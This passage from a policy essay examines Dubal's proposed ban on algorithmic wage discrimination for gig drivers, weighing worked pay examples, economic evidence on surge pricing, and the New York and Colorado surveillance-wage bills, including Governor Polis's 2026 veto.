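Dubal also compares her proposal to the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which forbids sellers from charging competing buyers different prices for the same commodity. Uber has described drivers as users of its technology. On that view, a driver who gives up 40% of a fare pays twice as much for the same service as one who gives up 20%. But Dubal acknowledges the act may not apply to services, so she claims only that such differences in pay violate its spirit.

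The Robinson-Patman Act is a controversial model. *No, Reviving the Robinson-Patman Act Will Not Lead to More Competition* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that price discrimination can benefit consumers and that banning it does harm. The comparison shows that Congress has restricted individualized prices before, but not that the restriction worked well.

### Two drivers under each version

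Dubal leaves much of the ban's design open. She asks whether it should cover only firms with a controlling market share, whether a firm could pay all workers the same changing rate, and whether bonuses should be legal if all workers get the same offer. She also raises the possibility of banning all digitalized variable pay in every industry.

In an invented example, Elena and Tom each complete ten identical trips in five hours. The company offers Elena $12 a trip plus a $30 quest, so she earns $150, or $30 an hour. It offers Tom $10 a trip and no quest, so he earns $100, or $20 an hour.

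| Version of the ban | Elena's hourly pay | Tom's hourly pay | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | $30 | $20 | Vary trip rates and bonuses by driver |
| Only distance, driving time, location and time of day may set pay, above a floor | $24 at $12 a trip, or $20 at $10 | Same as Elena | Choose the lower rate, or send one driver more trips |
| Bonuses only if offered to all | $30 | $26 | Pay different trip rates |
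| One algorithmic rate for everyone, no quests | $24 at $12 a trip, or $20 at $10 | Same as Elena | Change the rate from day to day |
| Only firms with market power covered | $30 at an exempt firm | $20 at an exempt firm | Carry on as before, if exempt |

Limiting the permitted data makes Elena's and Tom's pay equal because their trips are identical. It also abolishes the quest, since the number of trips a driver has completed is not on the list. But the company could equalize their pay by cutting Elena's to Tom's level, and the wage floor would prevent this only if it were above $20 an hour.

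The floor matters more when work is scarce. Suppose both drivers get $12 a trip, but in the five hours the company sends Elena ten trips and Tom only six. Tom earns $72, which the company would have to raise to $82.50 if the floor were California's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50 an hour. Elena would still make $24 an hour to Tom's $16.50. Dubal's definition covers decisions about who gets which work, but the footnote restricts only the data used to determine pay, so a statute would need a separate rule to cover dispatch. It would also have to specify whether the floor is a guaranteed minimum, as in this calculation, or a base wage to which trip pay is added.

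Equal bonus offers do not remove the $2 difference in trip rates. They also do not guarantee that both drivers can earn the bonus, because a company could offer everyone the same quest but send some drivers too few trips to finish it.

A single algorithmic rate removes pay differences between drivers at any given moment but does little to make pay predictable. Elena and Tom could both earn $24 an hour on Monday and $20 on Tuesday without knowing why. This version would satisfy someone who objects mainly to unequal pay, but not drivers who compare the job to gambling.

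Teachout proposes the market-power version, treating personalized wages as a monopoly problem. *Algorithmic Personalized Wages* (2023) recommends exploring bans or limits on "first-degree" labor price discrimination, in which a firm pays each worker the least that person will accept. Exempting smaller firms because their workers can go elsewhere would work only if those workers knew they were underpaid, and a small firm can hide its formula as easily as a large one. Teachout's proposal in *Surveillance Wages* is less limited by firm size. It would require employers, "especially large ones", to pay for the job on a structured scale instead of tailoring pay to individual profiles.

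The broadest version of the ban would stop the company from paying either driver by the trip, as would a strict ban on digitalized piece pay. The company would then probably have to pay by the hour.

### Whether surge pay would survive

Surge pay is the hardest case. Dubal includes demand among the inputs in her definition of algorithmic wage discrimination and omits it from her list of permitted data. The list does include location and time of day, so a company could publish a higher rate for the streets around a stadium on Saturday nights, but it could not raise the rate in response to rain or a match going to extra time.

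If the ban allowed one algorithmic rate for everyone, the company could still raise pay in the rain, as long as every driver in the area got the same increase. It is unclear from Dubal's text which version of the ban she would choose. Either version would address her complaint that two drivers in the same place see different surges, but her complaint that pay is unpredictable suggests she would prefer the stricter one.

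The wording Dubal and Negrón proposed in 2025 is tougher on surge pay. It would ban using real-time data to automate pay structures, such as bonus tiers and productivity penalties, or the calculation of individual wages. Their fallback version would ban only automated wage calculation. Both versions would protect contractors, and the fallback would expressly apply to waiting time.

This wording shifts the test from whether pay is unequal to how it is calculated. Read literally, it would clearly make surge pay illegal, even if the surge treats all drivers alike, because software calculates it from live demand. Pay by the mile might be illegal too, if the app measures the distance as the driver goes. Yet Tom's $10 offer might be legal if the company based it on his record from last year, because old data is not obviously "real-time". A ban aimed at personalization would need to cover stored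 data as well.

### The economic case for variable pay

Economists' main argument for surge pay is that it brings drivers to where passengers need them. Uber's researchers tested this using an outage that kept some drivers in ten major cities from seeing the map of surge prices, while others could still see it. According to *Surge Pricing Moves Uber’s Driver-Partners*, seeing the map explained 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. It drew them toward higher prices and raised their revenue on surged trips.

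If pay could not respond to demand, passengers might struggle to find a car when they most wanted one. *Regulating TNCs* (2019), a mathematical study of ride-hail regulation, cites earlier research suggesting that surge pricing is likely to benefit everyone for this reason, and gives the example of a rainy evening. Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber's surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017) also reports that both workers and consumers can gain.

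More recent estimates are less favorable to drivers. In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) compared surge pricing with a uniform price whose overall level Uber would choose. For every $100 of gross revenue, surge pricing left riders $3.57 better off, drivers 98 cents worse off, and Uber's current profits 50 cents lower. Riders at all income levels gained, while drivers who worked long hours, especially women, lost the most.

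By these figures, the drivers Dubal worries about most lose from surge pricing, but riders gain more than three times what drivers lose. A legislature could therefore keep surge pay and try to compensate drivers another way, for example with a higher wage floor.

Surge pay can also make driver shortages worse. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) compared surges at Washington's Reagan National Airport with estimated demand and linked the surges to unusual shortages of drivers. Its model of drivers' incentives suggests that dynamic pricing itself can contribute to them.

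All this evidence concerns pay that varies with demand. None of it shows a benefit from offering different surges to two drivers on the same street. If the purpose is to direct drivers to where they are needed, a surge that everyone can see and earn should be enough.

Flexible hours are a separate benefit. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen et al.) uses Uber drivers' hourly earnings to estimate how the lowest pay they would accept changed from hour to hour. It calculates that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's arrangement as they would from a less flexible one, and that they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work inflexible hours at the same wages. A scheduled shift at a predictable wage may be useless to a parent who can drive only when a child is asleep.

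Dubal replies that employers choose to impose fixed shifts on their employees, which the law does not require. She cites a delivery company, Bring Your Package, that hired its contractors as employees in anticipation of AB5, a 2019 California law that made it harder to classify workers as contractors. A study found that the workers kept the flexibility they wanted and the company lost no efficiency. She also calls gig work "far from flexible", because drivers who ignore the incentives to work at particular times can lose money.

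One company is weak evidence about a whole industry, and a firm that has to pay for waiting time has a reason to limit how many people can log on. Dubal notes that the delivery app Caviar used disincentives to do this. But the number of drivers need not fall. *Regulating TNCs* presents a model in which a higher minimum wage benefits both drivers and passengers at the platform's expense, partly because passengers care how quickly a car arrives. The flexibility objection is therefore strongest against a ban on piece pay combined with a requirement to pay for waiting time. It is much weaker against a rule that Elena and Tom must get the same offer, because both could still log on when they liked.

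Variable pay can also reward effort. Under a flat hourly wage, a driver who takes every trip earns no more than one who keeps declining them, so the company may turn to acceptance rules or closer supervision. Dubal expects a ban to push firms toward an employment model and welcomes this, but some drivers took the job to get away from a boss. Teachout questions how well incentives work, citing experiments at the Hawthorne electrical works in the 1920s, where group pressure affected output more than higher pay did. Those experiments are a weak guide to people who drive alone. A quest open to all drivers on the same terms rewards effort just as well as a personalized one, which is a better answer to the concern about effort.

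Personalized pay has its own economic defense, which Kala's invented figures illustrate. Suppose ten passengers will each pay $20, and of ten drivers, seven will accept $8 and three want $14. If Uber must make every driver the same offer, it will choose $8, which leaves it $84 from seven trips, over $14, which leaves it $60 from ten. With personalized offers, all ten trips take place, Uber keeps $102, and no driver earns less than under the uniform $8 offer. In this case, the ban would leave three passengers without rides and three drivers with less work.

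If instead only four drivers will accept $8 and six want $14, Uber earns more from a uniform offer of $14 than from one of $8, so all ten passengers get a ride without personalization. Personalized offers would add no trips and would only shift $6 to Uber from each of the four drivers willing to work for less. Which case is more common depends on how drivers' reservation wages are distributed, and the platforms hold most of the data needed to find out.

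## How the proposal entered state and federal bills

Dubal's article left open how a legislature should word the ban. She helped to answer that question in February 2025, when she, Teachout and thirteen advocacy and research organizations put their names to AI Now Institute's *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages* (2025). It urges states to ban both practices and repeatedly cites her article as evidence on wages.

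Two of the thirteen organizations later worked on a Colorado bill. Pat Garofalo, who directs state and local policy at one of them, was "deeply involved in the crafting and passage" of the bill, according to American Economic Liberties Project's *Gov. Polis's Surveillance Pricing Veto Aligns with Big Tech* (2026). The other, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), testified in its favor. Their work links Dubal's article to the Colorado bill through the 2025 report, but it does not show that Dubal drafted any of the bill. For the New York and federal bills, the only evidence of her influence is their resemblance to the report.

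### Why the coalition joined wages to prices

The coalition treats surveillance prices and surveillance wages as one technique, in which a firm uses personal data to find a person's "pain point," meaning the most a shopper will pay or the least a worker will accept.

There was also a legal reason to combine them. Most employment laws protect only employees, but the coalition argues that consumer-protection laws should protect contractors too. A consumer-protection law that bans algorithmic wage discrimination could therefore cover Uber drivers without anyone first having to settle whether they are employees.

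Pricing had already drawn public attention. In October 2024, shoppers reacted with alarm to news that the supermarket chain Kroger was exploring facial recognition, and in January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission published findings on personalized pricing software. The coalition considers wages the more serious problem because workers who need the income cannot easily quit, whereas shoppers can often refuse to buy.

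The coalition's most alarming examples of surveillance wages are hypothetical, such as a worker who earns less because she took out a payday loan. It also cites a real dispute in Japan, where IBM began using an algorithmic "compensation advisor" in 2019. The workers' union found that its members' performance scores for bonuses averaged 63.6%, compared with 100% for other employees. These figures don't show whether the software or the managers who used it caused the gap.

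The report sets out five principles for legislation. A ban should apply without proof that a firm has market power, harms competition or disadvantages a protected group. It should target individualized prices and wages that rely on surveillance data. It should protect contractors as well as employees, and treat scheduling and other terms that affect earnings as part of the wage. A firm that claims an exception should have to prove it qualifies. Officials and private individuals should be able to sue for damages large enough to deter violations.

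These principles are narrower than Dubal's 2023 proposal. They would let firms change wages with market conditions, so surge pay could continue if every driver in an area got the same increase. The coalition also suggests that states could allow pay based on disclosed measures of job performance. None of the five principles requires a wage floor or forbids waivers. The proposal that reached legislatures would therefore have banned personalized pay but left much of the variable pay that Dubal criticizes legal.

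### The first bills

Colorado's first attempt, House Bill 25-1264, was introduced on 18 February 2025, the same month as the report. Its lead House sponsors were Democrats Javier Mabrey and Lorena García. The bill would have prohibited using automated systems and surveillance data to inform individualized prices or wages (Colorado General Assembly, 2025).

Business groups opposed the bill. Meghan Dollar of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce argued that it would discourage employers from using modern technology to make workplaces more efficient (Law Week Colorado's *Bill Targeting Prices, Wages Set by Surveillance Data Shelved by Colorado Legislature* (2025)). The draft would also have unintentionally prevented consumer discounts, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *While the bill wasn’t intended to prevent discounts*. Airbnb's lobbyists registered as "monitoring" the bill, and the ACLU of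 Colorado registered in support (FastDemocracy's *Prohibit Surveillance Data to Set Prices and Wages* (2025)). On 22 April the sponsors asked the House Judiciary Committee to postpone the bill indefinitely, which ended it for the year (Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB25-1264* (2025)).

Colorado and four other states, including California, Georgia and Illinois, had related proposals that year. In Congress, Representatives Greg Casar and Rashida Tlaib introduced the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act in July 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Bill Introduced to Ban Use of AI For ‘Surveillance-Based Pricing and Wages’* (2025), the act would ban automated systems from setting individual wages for employees doing the same job. This is close to Dubal's principle of equal pay for equal work, but a law limited to employees would not cover the drivers she studied. The immediate cause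 of the bill was a dispute about prices. Delta had told investors it was expanding its use of AI to set fares, but denied using personal data to do so.

California's legislature turned to other workplace uses of AI. In May 2026 the state Senate passed SB 947, a revival of the "No Robo Bosses Act" that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. In *Punching In*, Marr (2026) describes the surviving workplace bills as covering automated discipline, worker surveillance and job losses from AI. Such laws could limit the data employers collect, but limits on data collection do not forbid employers to pay two people differently for the same work.

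Dubal backed the Colorado and Maryland proposals in *AI Shouldn't Be Setting Prices or Wages. States Need to Push Back*, published in Governing in April 2026. She cited the audit of AI vendors she did with Negrón as evidence that the practice was spreading. She also argued that if employers relabel wages as bonuses or performance adjustments, states will collect less payroll tax, and less predictably. She cited a National Employment Law Project estimate that such systems cost Connecticut $60 million a year in unemployment insurance contributions.

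The tax argument is weak for ordinary employees, because American payroll taxes generally apply to bonuses as well as salaries. It is stronger for contractors, since companies usually pay no unemployment contributions for them. But that lost revenue results from the workers' legal status, and a ban on personalized pay would not recover it.

### New York's bill

New York State Senate's *S. 9132* (2026), which Senator Gonzalez introduced on 5 February, deals only with wages. It would add a section titled "Surveillance wages prohibited" to the state's labor law. The section would forbid employers to combine a "wage-fixing algorithm" with personal or behavioral data to set or recommend pay.

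A wage-fixing algorithm is any computational process that sets or recommends pay for an individual or group. The definition excludes tools that use only job requirements, job performance, qualifications, labor market conditions and the local cost of living. Personal data includes credit history, purchases, political affiliations, browsing and location. Behavioral data includes a person's habits, preferences and vulnerabilities.

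A hospital could therefore use software to pay nurses more for experience or during a local shortage. If the software also factored in their debts, it would lose its exemption and the hospital would break the law. Customer reviews do not count as job performance, so an employer could not use star ratings either. This restriction on reviews is stricter than the coalition's report, which would allow disclosed criteria related to performance and does not rule out reviews.

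The bill is harder to apply to ride-hail companies. It exempts location data that a company uses solely to calculate a fare from the mileage and duration of a trip between pickup and drop-off. The exemption would cover a mileage rate, but perhaps not surge pay that depends on where the driver is waiting. It suggests that the drafters expected the law to cover ride-hail drivers. Yet the prohibition applies to an "employer", and the bill does not define that term to include companies that hire contractors, so Uber could easily argue that the prohibition does not apply to it.

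For each violation, a worker could recover actual losses or $3,000, whichever was larger, and triple damages if the violation was willful or egregious. An employer that underpaid a hundred workers by $50 each would owe $300,000 instead of $5,000 if a court counted one violation per worker. The state attorney general could also sue to make the employer give up its profits from the violation. In either kind of case, the employer would have to prove that a difference in pay was due only to lawful factors.

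S9132 was still in committee in March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S09132* (2026). A second Senate bill, S8872, would also ban algorithmic wage-setting, with exceptions, and let workers sue. In June the legislature passed a ban on surveillance pricing, which concerns what shoppers pay, according to Campbell's *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026).

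### Colorado's second bill

Mabrey tried again in February 2026 with House Bill 26-1210, this time with Jennifer Bacon as the other lead sponsor in the House. The bill covered both prices and wages, and came closer than New York's bill to covering the work that Dubal studied. The final text, Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* (2026), defines a "worker" as anyone who performs work for pay, including a contractor, unless a government engages them. Its definition of a "wage" includes bonuses and task assignments that directly affect earnings. The bill would therefore have covered how Uber distributes trips, which Dubal's list of permitted data leaves out.

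The bill prohibited "individualized wage setting", which meant making an algorithm that analyzes surveillance data a substantial factor in a wage offer. Surveillance data is information about a person's characteristics, online behavior or biometrics that a firm obtains by observation, inference or surveillance, including data it buys. "Individualized" included pay for a class or tier of people with particular characteristics, so firms could not have avoided the ban by sorting workers into groups.

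A firm could still personalize wages if it used only data directly related to a worker's seniority or to the tasks the worker was hired to do, including performance and new business. Before hiring workers, it had to tell them what data it used and how. It also had to publish procedures for workers to request an explanation and challenge inaccurate data.

Suppose software offers Tom $10 a trip because it predicts he will accept, and offers Elena $12 because it predicts she would refuse $10. The bill would have banned this if the software based its predictions on their debts or browsing. But it would have let the company pay Elena more for finishing trips faster, if the company disclosed how it measured speed. The exception would therefore have permitted much of the productivity-based pay that Dubal counts as the first kind of algorithmic wage discrimination, including bonuses tied to camera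 scores.

The exception is difficult to apply to a driver's record of accepting low offers. A company could argue that accepting trips is one of a driver's tasks, so data about it falls within the exception. The bill required only that the data relate directly to the work, not that better performance earn better pay. On that reading, Uber could disclose that it uses acceptance history and then offer less to the drivers who accept most readily. A court might reject this argument, but the bill could have ruled it out with a clause excluding from the exception any prediction of what a worker will accept.

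| | Dubal's proposal | New York S9132 | Colorado HB26-1210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers protected | Contractors and employees | Workers of an "employer", which the bill does not define | Contractors and employees outside government |
| Pay based on individual performance | Forbidden in the version for ride-hail and delivery | Allowed, but not if based on customer reviews | Allowed with disclosure |
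| Pay that follows demand | Absent from the list of permitted data | Allowed, with doubts about location data | No express exception |
| Wage floor for all hours | Yes | No | No |
| Express ban on waivers | Yes | No | No |
| Enforcement | Public and private, in Dubal and Negrón's 2025 version | Attorney general, labor commissioner and workers | Remedies under the state's consumer-protection law |

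Neither bill makes an exception for workers who consent to personalized pay, so a click-through agreement should not be a defense. The American Economic Liberties Project criticizes Maryland's 2026 law on grocery prices for having a consent loophole. Without an express ban on waivers, though, courts would still have to decide whether workers could sign away their right to sue. Companies could also invoke arbitration clauses, as Uber and Lyft did in *Gill*.

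As introduced, the Colorado bill gave officials and workers separate rights to sue. The final version instead made a violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act and relied on the remedies already in that law. It would also have let the attorney general write rules to implement the ban.

### The veto and the argument about discounts

The Colorado Senate passed the bill by 19 votes to 15 on 6 May 2026, and the House repassed the amended version the next day by 41 to 23. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, vetoed it on 2 June. The bill never became law, although the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026) still describes its summary as that of the bill "as enacted". Law-firm notes from before the veto can also mislead readers. For example, Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado HB 26-1210 Prohibiting Surveillance Pricing and Wage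 Setting* (2026) explains the bill, which would have been the country's most comprehensive law of its kind.

Polis objected mainly that the bill was too broad. He wrote in his veto letter that it would capture any technology that "incidentally influences a price or wage amount" (quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis*, 2026). The bill's text does not support this description, because the bill applied only where an algorithm was a "substantial factor", which it defined as more than a minimal or "incidental" one. That threshold is still low, and Polis could fairly have objected that firms would struggle to know when they had crossed it.

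He also argued that the bill would penalize lower prices as well as higher ones, depriving people of discounts. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce made the same argument about promotions and loyalty pricing, and the National Retail Federation's *Polis veto protects low prices, discounts and rewards for Colorado consumers* (2026) praised the veto for similar reasons. The Travel Technology Association, which represents online travel agencies and short-term rental platforms, objected to the effect on travel prices and the risk of lawsuits, according to Puresource News. None of these arguments justifies letting Uber offer two drivers different pay for the same trip.

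The US Chamber of Commerce did mention pay in its letter to Polis. Richards (2026), in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis*, warned that the bill's definition of surveillance data could cover common "compensation tools", but gave no example. He also wanted only public officials to enforce the bill, saying that private lawsuits would encourage abusive litigation over technical violations. The coalition had anticipated this argument and replied that attorneys general lack the money and staff to enforce such laws on their own.

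EPIC rejected the claim that the bill would have ended familiar discounts. Its *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's long list of exemptions covered loyalty programs, student and senior discounts, refunds and offers to customers who were about to cancel. Polis answered that he took little comfort in such a list because it might omit a harmless discount. Garofalo's accusation that he sided with dominant corporations over working people does not address that concern.

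The debate over discounts left the bill's problems with wages largely unexamined. The bill expressly allowed prices to vary with supply and demand but had no matching exception for wages. Surge pay based on drivers' live locations might therefore have been illegal even if every driver in the area got the same offer. The coalition had recommended in its report that wages be allowed to follow market conditions.

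Geographic pay raises a similar problem. The final bill no longer allowed employers to base individualized wages on cost-of-living data, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2026). An employer could have broken the law by using software and home addresses to pay remote staff more in Denver than in a cheaper town. New York's bill avoids this because its permitted inputs include labor market conditions and the local cost of living.

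A personalized raise is the wage equivalent of a personalized discount. According to the coalition's report, Amedisys, a home health company, uses a model to predict which employees may leave. Colorado's bill might have forbidden an employer from using such a prediction to offer a worker a raise, even though the raise would help that worker. But the same model would also identify colleagues likely to stay without a raise. Allowing the raises while banning the lower offers would be difficult, because both come from the same estimate of what each person will accept.

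Polis also based his veto on Senate Bill 26-189, a law on automated decisions that he had recently signed. He said it would give workers more transparency when such tools produced an unfair wage and would make firms accountable for violations of anti-discrimination law (Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages*). Dubal considers this kind of disclosure insufficient on its own.

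### The prospects for 2027

After the veto, Mabrey promised to reintroduce the bill next session and challenged the Democrats running for governor to say whether they would sign it, according to Common Dreams (2026). EPIC urged the legislature to pass the bill again.

Phil Weiser, the state's Democratic attorney general, won the election for governor on 3 November 2026 (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*). He will replace Polis early in 2027. Weiser had taken no known public position on the bill by early December. Its supporters will also have to rebuild their majority in the Senate, where it passed by only four votes and 21 of the 35 seats were on the November ballot.

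States have made more progress on prices than on wages. In July 2026 New Jersey became the third state to enact a law curbing surveillance pricing, after Maryland and Connecticut, according to EPIC's *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban with Private Right of Action* (2026). New Jersey's law covers only groceries, so it avoids many of the disputes that Colorado's broader bill provoked. A bill covering only wages could likewise avoid the argument over consumer discounts, but it might lose the support of people who care mainly about grocery prices. After the veto, Mabrey defended the 2026 bill by saying that nearly 80% of Coloradans supported a ban on using personal data to set prices, but that figure does not measure support for a ban on personalized wages.
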